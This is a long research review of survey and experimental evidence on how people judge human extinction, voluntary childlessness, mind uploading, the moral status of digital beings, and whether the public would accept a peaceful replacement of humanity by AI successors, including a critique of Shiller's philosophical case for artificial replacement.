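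The answers also depend on whether the question involves a trade-off. In Study 1a, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it, compared with the 2% they thought the world was spending. Neither question required people to give anything up, but the ranking in Study 2 did, because participants could move one issue up only by moving another down.

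*The long term future* shows the same pattern. Respondents strongly agreed that we should do more to help future generations (6.0 out of 7) but were close to neutral about paying taxes five percentage points higher to do so (4.3). Even the 6.0 may be too high, because respondents had just read a passage in favour of helping future generations and, as one commenter pointed out, people readily agree with a proposal when the question leaves out its costs.

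Participants also disagreed widely about where to rank preventing extinction, so its sixth place is a poor guide to what individuals thought. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues. Random ranking would have given about 2.29, and a larger figure means that the ranks were concentrated towards the two ends of the list. Many participants must have ranked it at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom.

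## Whether the cause of the end, and who chose it, changes the judgment

Participants in the sterilization condition read that a catastrophe would make everyone sterile, but not what would cause it or whether anybody wanted it. Knutsson (2022), a philosopher who asks which paths to human extinction are morally permissible, distinguishes voluntary childlessness, forced sterilization by a virus, collective suicide and the killing of everyone. Even if nobody dies early, people could stop having children by choice or because they were forcibly sterilized.

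| How everyone ends up childless | Does anyone intend the end of humanity? | Do those affected consent? | Action or omission? | Original cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sterilizing virus evolves, and nobody can stop it | No | No | Neither | Nature |
| Governments decline to pay for a vaccine against the virus | They foresee it but don't intend it | No | Omission | Nature |
| A company keeps selling a pesticide that it knows will sterilize everyone | It foresees it but doesn't intend it | No | Action | Humans |
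| Terrorists release a sterilizing chemical | Yes | No | Action | Humans |
| Everyone volunteers for sterilization in order to end humanity | Yes | Yes | Action | Humans |
| Every couple decides against children for its own reasons | No | Yes | Omission | Humans |

A religious reader might name God as the cause in the first row. The pesticide and terrorist cases differ only in intention, and the terrorist and volunteer cases only in consent, so researchers could test the effect of either feature by asking people to compare the two cases that differ in it. Published experiments that make these comparisons for extinction are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller cases, in which somebody harms a few people or one couple has no children.

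These features mainly affect how wrongly somebody acted, rather than how bad the outcome is. But someone angry at the terrorists may well rate the outcome as worse in a survey.

### Harm as a goal and harm as a side effect

Suppose a general bombs a village because he wants the deaths to terrify the enemy. Another general bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the same number of villagers will die. The first uses the deaths as a means to his goal, while for the second they are a side effect. People tend to judge the first more harshly.

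*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, a meta-analysis that pools results from 24,058 participants, found that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect. The difference is 0.87 standard deviations when separate groups judge the two kinds of harm. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person judging harm as a means will be harsher than a random person judging it as a side effect about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The researchers call the overall difference small, although by the usual rule of thumb anything above 0.8 is large. Some studies found no difference, especially when the person doing the harm had no personal contact with the victim.

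This suggests that people would condemn the terrorists more than the pesticide company, and someone who released a plague to kill everyone more than leaders who let a war escalate until nobody was left. It also suggests that they would condemn the volunteers who want humanity to end more than a couple who stay childless because they would rather travel.

The difference might shrink when the victim is the whole species. Personal contact with the victim is one of the conditions that seem to strengthen the effect, and nobody can end humanity that way. People also accept "it was only a side effect" as an excuse more readily when the benefit is large compared with the harm. The second general can point to the weapons the factory would have made. A company that sterilizes eight billion people as a side effect of improving harvests has no such defence, and many people might consider it as wicked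 as the terrorists.

Knutsson mentions a more realistic case, in which a new biotechnology could greatly reduce illness but carries some risk of ending humanity. Its developers don't know that they will do harm, so they resemble neither general, and we can't tell from these experiments how harshly people would judge them.

### Causing harm and letting it happen

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm less harshly when someone lets it happen than when someone causes it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). On the same bell-curve assumption, a random person judging the action would be harsher than one judging the omission about 62% of the time (54% to 71% across the confidence interval). The difference was larger for judgments of morality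 and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

People will therefore probably blame the governments that refuse to fund a vaccine less than the company that sells the pesticide. A similar comparison can be made for mass killing by an asteroid. Knutsson cites a website that urges activists to infiltrate and sabotage programmes meant to deflect asteroids. He doesn't discuss sabotage further and defends only ordinary political acts, such as arguing openly that the money would be better spent on preventing violence. If an asteroid struck, both the saboteur and the voters who cut the budget could have contributed to the same eight billion deaths, but most people would presumably blame the saboteur far more.

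Omission bias applies less clearly to childlessness, because the bias concerns harm. A couple who don't have a child harm nobody unless a life that never begins counts as a loss. People who don't count it as a loss see no harm to excuse. Omission bias might help explain why people who do see value in an extra happy person would still not blame the couple.

People may also judge omissions more leniently when other people could help. A bystander who fails to call an ambulance can hope that somebody else will. If only one government can make the vaccine, humanity's survival depends on that government, and its refusal may seem little better than an attack. The meta-analysis found some indication that role responsibility affects how differently people judge acts and omissions, but it included too few studies to draw firm conclusions about what makes the difference larger or smaller.

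### One couple's choice and everybody's

A terrorist who sterilizes the world overrides the wishes of nearly everyone who hoped for a child. If consent matters to people, they should judge this much more harshly than an extinction that everyone chose. Consent matters for killing too, but a collective suicide of all humanity would kill small children, who can't consent. Voluntary childlessness needs consent only from people old enough to become parents, so it is the only one of Knutsson's four routes to extinction that everyone involved could agree to.

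YouGov's *What Americans think about overpopulation, birth rates and children* offers some evidence that Americans dislike compulsion. The poll tested statements by Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. More people agreed than disagreed (41% to 35%) that humanity will "breed itself into oblivion" unless births and deaths balance out. But only 24% agreed that the country needs population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", while 48% disagreed. Some of those 48% may object to any population control, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the word "compulsion". The statement also concerned compulsion meant to save humanity, and people would surely be less willing to accept compulsion meant to end it.

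Consent can also make the judgment harsher. If everyone chooses to have no children, nobody is a victim of forced sterilization, but there are people to blame. The psychologist Leslie Ashburn-Nardo studied this on the scale of a single couple by having 197 American undergraduates evaluate a married man or woman who had chosen to have either two children or none. The students felt more moral outrage towards those who had chosen none, and thought them less fulfilled. In a press release from IUPUI, her university at the time, she said the data suggest that people see not having children "not only as atypical, or surprising, but also as morally wrong".

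That is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison, because the students may have felt more outrage towards childless people than towards parents but little towards either. *Stigmatization of Voluntarily Childfree Women and Men in the UK* repeated the experiment with 199 people and again found that participants considered people without children less fulfilled. However, the difference seemed to consist of an expectation that they would regret their decision, which a second study with 329 people confirmed. The British results didn't support Ashburn-Nardo's conclusion that outrage explains why people think the childless are less fulfilled. Exploratory results did suggest that participants who wanted children saw people who had chosen not to have any as morally inferior.

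A later article, *Evidence of a negative bias toward people who are childfree by choice* (2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of choice because it also covers people who wanted children but couldn't have them. Participants generally rated people who had chosen not to have children least positively, seeing them as competent but cold. Hedrih (2026), in *Childfree people are viewed as competent but lacking in warmth*, describes this as the result of three studies.

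If people applied both reactions to the whole species, they might think a freely chosen end better than one caused by a sterilizing virus, but think worse of the people who live through the chosen end. A survey with only one question, such as "How bad would this be?", could mix the two reactions together.

When pollsters ask directly, few people condemn a woman for not wanting children. Population Connection (2025), an American advocacy group, asked respondents to choose between two statements. The first, that not every woman wants children and that women should have the opportunity to pursue careers and passions, was chosen by 86%. Only 8% chose the second, which calls women who don't want children selfish. The second statement is so harsh that people with milder objections probably chose the first. Attitudes also change over time. Public acceptance of voluntary childlessness in the Netherlands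 rose from 20 to 90 per cent in thirty years, according to the title of a 2010 Dutch study cited in the UK article on stigmatization.

People who accept one woman's decision not to have children can still worry about what happens if many others make the same decision. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 American adults in September 2025, and 53% said that fewer people choosing to have children would have a negative impact on the United States, up six percentage points in a year. But 56% wanted the federal government to stay out of the matter, so at least 9% must have given both answers, and the actual share is probably much larger.

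This is a mild version of the contrast Henry Sidgwick drew between one person's celibacy and everybody's. A childless couple does no noticeable damage as long as others have children, so people can approve of each such couple without approving of a world where every couple is childless. But Pew asked about one country, and respondents may have been thinking of pensions, schools or a shortage of workers. A country can also make up for missing births with immigrants, which humanity as a whole can't do.

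A freely chosen extinction is also hard to believe. If 99% of people decided not to have children, the remaining 1% would still be 80 million people, more than enough to keep the species going. Participants who read that everyone chose to stop might suspect that someone had pressured the last few, and so judge a more coercive scenario than the one described.

### Surveys on voluntary extinction

Surveys that ask directly whether humanity should choose to die out are hard to find. The closest is probably a Harris Poll of 1,054 American adults in the summer of 2022, which the Archbridge Institute published. Twenty percent agreed that people should stop having children because of the harm it causes to other people, animals or the environment, and 34% agreed that people should stop because their children's quality of life will be poor. Among young adults, the figures were 25% and 42%.

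If everyone followed this advice, humanity would die out in little more than a century. Yet only 7% to 9% of Coleman and colleagues' participants called extinction in the next hundred years good. If the Harris respondents were similar, more than half of the 20% didn't think this result would be good. They most likely read "people should stop" as "more people should have small families". The 34% agreed with a reason that concerns the children themselves, and many of them might change their minds if they expected those children to have good lives.

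Research on antinatalism also suggests that few of the 20% want humanity to end. *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes a five-question measure of antinatalist views. Self-described antinatalists on Reddit scored 2.8 standard deviations higher than the general sample. If the scores in both groups were about equally spread out, at most about one in nine people in the general sample could have scored as high as the average antinatalist, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would be about one in 400.

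Agreement with antinatalism may also reflect mood. People who scored higher on the scale tended to be less satisfied with their lives. Schönegger (2022), in *What's up with anti-natalists*, found that depression was related to antinatalist views in a lay population, and a follow-up study replicated the pattern. The share of people who welcome a childless future could therefore rise or fall without anyone changing their moral principles. This doesn't show that antinatalists are mistaken, since unhappy people might be more realistic about life.

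### Nature, humans or God

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied who or what people believe will end the world. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline or evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. About a third believed the world would end within their lifetime.

The researchers' questionnaire measures five beliefs: how near the end is, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Participants then read about one kind of risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. They said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against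 it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), such action included spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who expected humans to cause the end saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. Someone can hold both beliefs, for example by expecting God to end the world through a war that humans start. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on divine causation, but both religious and nonreligious people thought that humans play an important part in the fate of the species.

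People who believed the end was near also tended to show more support for extreme action, which contradicts the idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. The University of California, Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that a sense of personal control also went with more support for extreme action. According to StudyFinds, these beliefs together account for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate.

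People who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported more extreme action against those risks. The researchers found this puzzling, and the pattern remained after they took religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking into account. The actions themselves may partly explain it. Someone who hopes for a new world might like the idea of overthrowing the government whether or not it prevents a pandemic.

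Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, sometimes leading to a utopia, or the destruction of the Earth. Those who call the end good often expect something better to follow, such as a restored Earth for the righteous, so it would be a mistake to count them as pro-extinctionists. They may welcome the end because they don't think it will be final. This interpretation fits Lifshin's finding about belief in an immortal soul, which held across all five of his team's studies, according to PsyPost.

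The results suggest that people who blame a chemical company for imposed sterility would take the threat more seriously, while people who see it as God's will would be less willing to support drastic measures to restore fertility. The same should hold for a war that some people see as human folly and others as the fulfilment of a prophecy. Reactions to chosen childlessness are harder to predict, because a believer might see it as disobedience to God rather than part of God's plan, and DW's examples of risks don't include falling birth rates.

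Unlike the experiments on omission bias, this study concerns the whole world, so we don't have to generalise from one victim to billions. But it didn't measure how bad people thought extinction would be or how wrong they thought it would be to cause it. A person might oppose extreme action against a divinely ordained end because the action seems futile or impious, or because the end seems good. Only the last reason implies that extinction is not so bad. And because the researchers randomly assigned the risks people read about but not their beliefs, something else about religious believers could explain the pattern. The researchers tested the link between beliefs and responses to risk only in the United States, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

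None of the five beliefs is specifically about a purely natural end, such as an asteroid impact. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a study that may help to fill this gap. The study covers public views on extinction and on the catastrophes that could lead to it, and runs from May 2025 to April 2028 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The researchers plan nationally representative surveys and experiments, along with focus groups and interviews, and want to find out whether some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. Results are hard to find so far. The study's examples include volcanoes and asteroids as well as nuclear war, bioweapons and AI, so the surveys could show whether people respond differently to natural and human causes. The examples do not include infertility or voluntary childlessness.

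## How people react to gradual replacement by digital or artificial beings

If other beings replaced humans, they could finish humanity's scientific work and remember the dead. How much comfort people find in that may depend on who the successors are and how quickly the change happens. Researchers could vary these two factors separately.

The replacement could take anywhere from a year to thousands of years. The successors could be altered humans, whose ancestors edited their genes or added implants until their descendants no longer belonged to our species. They could also be uploaded minds, which are working computer copies of particular people's brains, or AI systems that were never people. The boundaries are unclear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises but does not answer the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans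 remained but digital emulations of them carried on.

Experiments that vary the speed of humanity's replacement or the type of successor are hard to find. Researchers have mostly asked about a single digital being, or about one man who uploads himself, so any conclusion about a whole species is an extrapolation. They have studied altered humans least. Someone could argue that a humanity which slowly turned itself into something else would lose little beyond its classification as Homo sapiens, since people already change their bodies with transplants, laser eye surgery and hormones. Researchers could easily ask the public whether they agree.

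### The moral weight of a digital human

In one online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, exact computer simulations of people, including their bodies and brains. The researchers told participants that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for pleasure and suffering as biological ones. Participants then compared digital humans and chimpanzees with typical humans on sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "the same as a typical human". The table gives the averages.

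| | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How bad it would be to harm one | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Capacity for suffering | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |

Participants thought digital humans were cleverer than chimpanzees, but that harming them was only about half as bad as harming chimpanzees. Few people may have held this average view of harm, though. The harm ratings for digital humans had a standard deviation of 36, whereas answers spread evenly across the slider would have had one of about 29, so many ratings must have been near one end or the other.

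This affects how great a loss gradual replacement would be. Let s be the weight someone gives to a digital life as a fraction of the weight they give to a biological one, and suppose that G digital people live instead of the F humans who would otherwise have lived. The loss of future lives is then w(F − sG), which reaches zero when G = F/s. At s = 0.44, it takes about 2.3 digital people to make up for each missing human. At s = 0, no number of digital people is enough. The slider is only a rough guide to s, because it measured how bad people think it is to harm someone rather than how good they think it is that someone exists. It also doesn't measure C, the value of humanity continuing, since a person might give digital people full moral weight and still not regard them as us.

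After giving these ratings, each participant had a four-round conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to argue that harming a chimpanzee or a digital human would be as bad as harming a typical human. The harm rating rose from 44.4 to 56.9 for digital humans and from 83.9 to 87.6 for chimpanzees.

After the conversation, answers about both digital humans and chimpanzees had moved a little under a quarter of the way from where they started to 100. The rise was much larger in points for digital humans because the answers about chimpanzees started closer to 100, so the result doesn't show that people are more open-minded about digital beings than about animals. Participants also saw their earlier answers and could change them, and it was obvious which way the conversation was meant to move them. The researchers acknowledged this and planned to question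 the same people again about a month later, which would show whether the change lasted.

### Doubt about feelings or dislike of the material

People may give digital humans little weight because they doubt that a computer can feel anything. Or they may care less about a being just because it runs on silicon, an attitude researchers call *substratism*, by analogy with racism and speciesism. Good evidence that digital beings can suffer should remove the doubt but might not reduce substratism, so predicting how attitudes will change depends on knowing which explanation is right.

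The researchers behind the conversation experiment favour the first explanation. In their data, each additional point of capacity for suffering went with 0.65 more points for the badness of harm, and each additional point of intelligence went with 0.12. We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap between chimpanzees and digital humans the doubt explains. Digital humans scored 33.6 points lower on suffering and 19.4 points higher on intelligence, so we would expect the badness of harming them to be lower by

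0.65 × 33.6 − 0.12 × 19.4 ≈ 19.5 points.

The actual gap was 39.5 points, and doubt about suffering explains about half of it. Substratism could account for some or all of the rest, as could a belief that harm to a simulation can be undone. Imprecise ratings may also have made the link with suffering look weaker than it is, in which case doubt explains more than half.

The researchers also estimated how much of the conversation's effect came from changing beliefs about suffering, and they report 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. The two numbers were probably swapped, since the chimpanzee rating rose by only 3.7 points. If so, changed beliefs about suffering account for roughly half of the rise for digital humans. Neither estimate establishes the direction of causation, because someone who finds digital people distasteful may be slow to accept that they suffer.

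Substratism looks more important in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, where it was one of the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave to AIs, along with being a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs, and techno-animism, the tendency to see technology as having a spirit. But a strong correlation isn't surprising, because saying that a being's material matters morally is almost the same as saying that you give AIs less consideration.

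There is therefore fairly good evidence that doubt explains a good part of the low weight, but only weak evidence about the rest. The data from the conversation experiment are public, and it would help to check whether participants who thought digital humans and chimpanzees equally capable of suffering still thought it less bad to harm the digital humans.

Participants had just read that digital humans would suffer exactly as we do, but on average they still rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at only 54 out of 100. A researcher who writes "the AI systems are conscious" in a vignette about succession therefore can't assume that readers will believe it.

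People also sometimes spare a machine they believe feels nothing. The psychologist Lucius Caviola described an experiment with three rounds in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*. In each round, participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button that made a chatbot beg them to stop hurting it. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button only about 1.4 times. Five cents is very little money and the pleas were unpleasant to read, but the result still suggests that a person's kindness to AI systems is a poor measure of how much they think those systems matter.

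### Emma

The closest thing to an experiment on different kinds of successor is a study by Caviola and Ali Ladak. They asked over 1,000 Americans to imagine that it is 2100 and that a new colleague, a warm, slightly shy woman called Emma, turns out to be an AI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings. Speaking from memory, Caviola put ChatGPT at about 10, the ant at about 45, the human close to 100 and the chimpanzee a little lower than the human.

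The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions. The first five build on one another.

| What participants read about Emma | Her average rating |
| --- | --- |
| She seems completely human in a one-hour video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| The participant also talks to her daily for a year and forms a strong bond | Still below the ant |
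| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She also has a lifelike robot body | Level with the ant |
| She was a human friend from childhood, and surgeons replaced her neurons with chips one at a time | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The abstract of *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* confirms that the gradual transition from a human had the largest effect. But the last Emma's rating could also have been higher because she shares childhood memories with the participant, keeps her biological body, chose the operation herself, or confirms at every step that she feels the same. The result therefore doesn't establish that people accept a successor more readily if it was once human or if the change comes gradually.

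Two further versions would separate the effects of speed and familiarity. In one, surgeons replace all the childhood friend's neurons in a single night instead of over ten years, with everything else the same. In the other, the patient is a stranger. Familiarity may matter a great deal, since most of humanity's successors would be strangers to any given person.

Participants again disagreed widely, especially about the more advanced versions of Emma. Caviola also warned that people are bad at predicting how they would feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. He asked whether Emma has feelings, which is a different question from whether it would be acceptable for a world of Emmas to replace ours.

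### What the public and AI researchers expect

How people react to being replaced by AI systems with no human origin depends a lot on whether they think such systems could ever feel anything. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults about this (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. The table gives the median answers.

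| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

So the typical American thought that AI systems with feelings would more likely than not exist by 2100. But Caviola also said in the interview that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. Differences in the questions may explain much of the conflict. People with no idea can put a slider near the middle, which raises the median forecast even though they hold no real belief. Dreksler and colleagues found that participants were on average only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts.

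The Sentience Institute reports that the Americans it surveyed about digital minds attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and showed more moral concern for its welfare.

Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups how an AI system should behave and be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. Both strongly agreed that it should answer for its actions and treat others well. They tended to agree that it deserved some protection, but supported protecting it far less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Support was lowest for autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and computing rights such as access to energy and self-development, although 49% of the public favoured computing rights.

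These answers are about machines that serve humans or live alongside them. A successor to humanity would need the things on the last list, because carrying on a civilization requires power over its resources and institutions. People who would deny the vote to a feeling machine while humans are around might still be glad if it outlived them, but the survey gives no reason to expect that.

Fifty-nine per cent of respondents also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and only 14% disagreed. Anyone who values future happiness should want humanity's successors to be conscious, because unconscious ones would feel no happiness and so leave w(F − sG) at its full value of wF. Most respondents may have been imagining a revolt, so they might answer differently if asked about a peaceful handover.

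### Approval of mind uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) told 952 people across four studies nearly the same story about a scientist who uploads his mind. He sends tiny machines into his brain, where they replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function onto a computer. When they finish, his body drops to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then said how much they approved of what he did, answering questions such as whether it should be illegal.

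Laakasuo and colleagues questioned 268 Americans online in a pilot study, then recruited 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, for their first experiment. Depending on the version of the story, a scientist uploaded his mind to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Approval didn't differ significantly among the four versions, and the researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself rather than to its destination.

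That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with about 40 people per version. A comparison between two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for the android over the computer. All four destinations also held the same human mind, so the result doesn't show how people would compare an uploaded mind with an AI system that was never human.

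The second library experiment, with 221 visitors, varied whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain activity, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither made a noticeable difference. Here each comparison had about 110 people on either side, which makes the result somewhat more informative. If it also holds for judgments about the whole species, people wouldn't be much more troubled by a world in which everyone left a dead body behind than by one in which everyone's heart kept beating.

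Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people see uploading as extending life rather than as dying. They say that participants who feared death approved of uploading more, as did those who condemned suicide. The second claim is doubtful. According to the paper, higher scores on its suicide questionnaire meant *greater* acceptance of suicide, and these scores went with approval of uploading. Either that description is wrong or the interpretation is reversed. If people who accept suicide are more likely to accept uploading, many participants may have seen the scientist's act as a kind of suicide. The link also disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' general moral outlook.

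A final study of 303 Finnish students confirmed the most consistent findings. People who cared about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the scientist more, while those familiar with science fiction approved more.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) gives a clearer measure of overall approval. It used a similar story with 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged about 4.2 overall, barely above the midpoint. The average was 4.58 among those who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. About a third of participants were atheists, so a more religious population would probably approve less. People who felt that their own lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less.

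*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, 2021) had already used data from the same participants to link approval of mind upload to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, the link remained after the researchers allowed for utilitarian preferences. Attitudes may be softening, however. Thornton, who built a website about two fictional uploaded characters, found that favourability had risen significantly over a few years, although awareness of the idea had hardly changed.

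In all of Laakasuo's stories, one adult volunteers and billions of humans remain. As with childlessness, people can accept one person's choice while dreading a world in which everyone makes it. Every version also replaced the neurons one by one, so these experiments can't show whether people approve more of gradual replacement than of sudden replacement.

### Slow change and what people notice

The best evidence on speed comes from climate research. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed people the same kind of warming trend as either continuous data, such as a town's average winter temperatures, or binary data, such as whether the lake froze each winter. Across experiments with 799 participants, those who saw binary data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater. If the ratings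 follow a bell curve, a random person from the binary group would give a higher rating than a random person from the continuous group about 61% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to binary data creating the illusion of a sudden shift.

Neither group saw a fast change, so the experiment tested the effect of how abrupt a trend looks. It suggests that, during gradual replacement, a graph of the falling human share of the population would alarm people less than a list of the years in which a human still sat on the highest court.

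People can stop noticing a gradual change without approving of it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States and found that people soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures once they had experienced them repeatedly. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on roughly two to eight years earlier. Yet the unusual temperatures continued to make their posts more negative.

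A slow change can also justify less alarm because it leaves time to adapt, to object and perhaps to turn back. Evidence that people react less to slow change therefore doesn't show whether they have overlooked something or judged correctly that there is less to worry about.

### One ending at two speeds

Suppose that eventually no biological humans remain, and that eight billion happy uploaded minds carry on our science, friendships and festivals. In the fast version, everyone alive chooses to upload within one year. In the slow version, the change takes two centuries. Some people upload in old age, others die in the ordinary way, and each generation has fewer biological children. Nobody comes under pressure or dies early in either version. (AI systems with no human origin wouldn't work for this example, because they could replace everyone within a year only if billions of people died or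 went elsewhere.)

In the fast version, about 22 million people leave their bodies every day. In the slow version, if the decline is steady, the biological share of the population falls by half a percentage point a year. Someone comparing the present with their memory of two to eight years ago would see a drop of only one to four points. The climate research predicts that people would remark less on the slow version, but not that they would like it more. They might still remark on a milestone that made the change look sudden, such as the closure of the last maternity ward.

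The research on digital humans predicts that many people would see a large loss in both the fast and slow versions, because the successors are the same and s doesn't depend on speed. But two centuries of living alongside uploaded grandparents could change s, and a ten-minute survey can't test that. Laakasuo's results suggest lukewarm approval of each decision to upload, with more opposition from religious people and those who care about purity. They don't show whether people would still approve when the last few biological humans were deciding. The story of Emma suggests that a known human past may help, which might favour the fast version, since everyone would remember the successors as friends and neighbours.

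A vignette experiment could compare the two versions directly, but participants would read about the beginning and the end within a minute, so they would notice the change however gradual it was in the story. If they still preferred the slow version, it would have to be for another reason, such as the time it gives people to adapt.

People might instead prefer the slow version because it contains more human life. A steady decline from eight billion people to zero over 200 years includes 800 billion years of biological human life, while the fast version includes almost none if it starts today. Researchers could match that total by having all eight billion people upload in the hundredth year, but no choice of dates would match both the total and the year humanity ends. Uploading everyone in the hundredth year would end humanity a century earlier than in the slow version, so people who want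 it to last as long as possible would still have a reason to prefer the slow one.

To study whether people notice gradual change, researchers would have to simulate living through it. They could show some participants 200 short yearly bulletins in order and show others only the first and last. All participants would then rate how much the world had changed and, separately, whether the change was good. If those who read every bulletin reported less change than the others but approved of it no more, they would resemble the Twitter users who had stopped mentioning the heat.

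## What the findings imply for public acceptance of AI succession

Someone could read the sterilization result as good news for anyone who wants AI to inherit the world. The reasoning would go like this:

1. People object to human extinction mainly because of the deaths.
2. A peaceful AI succession kills nobody.
3. So people would have little objection to a peaceful AI succession.

This is a prediction about the public. Philosophers who defend replacement argue instead about what people ought to want, and some of them expect the public to disagree.

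### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. It also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and ageing.

He then starts from most people's belief that we shouldn't enrich ourselves if doing so harms later generations far more than it benefits us. This holds even if our choice affects who is born. The people who will suffer most from global warming may owe their existence to the activities that caused it, so they can't complain that they would have been better off otherwise. It still seems wrong to leave them a ruined climate.

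Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we have reason to make the future much better when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. If each choice brings different people into existence, neither choice makes any particular person better or worse off. We can only compare how well off the people in each future would be, and in that comparison, refusing to raise the level looks much like lowering it. He adds that most policies with long-term effects do some harm, so we could justify hardly any of these policies if benefits to future people didn't count.

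Shiller argues that human lives are far from ideal, and that the land, energy and materials that sustain them could support artificial beings with much better lives. He concludes that once such beings are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and give them those resources.

That sounds more violent than he intends. He rules out coercion and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. He wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty, calling it only "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

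One objection is that we could use technology to perfect humans instead. Shiller replies that designing new minds will probably be easier than repairing ours, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that our flaws give life its depth. He answers that artificial beings could have flaws too, in whatever amount is best for them.

A third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more diverse than we are, but he also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, in which case humanity wouldn't be extinct. This could matter a great deal to the public, since people seem to prefer a small humanity that lasts a long time to a large one that doesn't. Many might accept an AI civilization with a million humans living in it but reject one with none.

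The evidence gives Shiller some support. Ordinary people tend to prefer a smaller, happier population to a larger, less happy one, and he is asking for happier beings. But they also doubt that digital beings feel much, and Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds.

Shiller's argument also requires that replacement do little harm to living people. If Scheffler is right that people would lose heart without new generations, the harm could be great. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But people could create artificial offspring and still have children, so Danaher's point about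 meaning doesn't by itself favour replacement.

Shiller expects "a great deal of skepticism". He thinks people are attached to their own species, and compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. He accepts that a reader might treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. So he doesn't support the prediction that the public would hardly mind replacement.

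### Worthy successors and their critics

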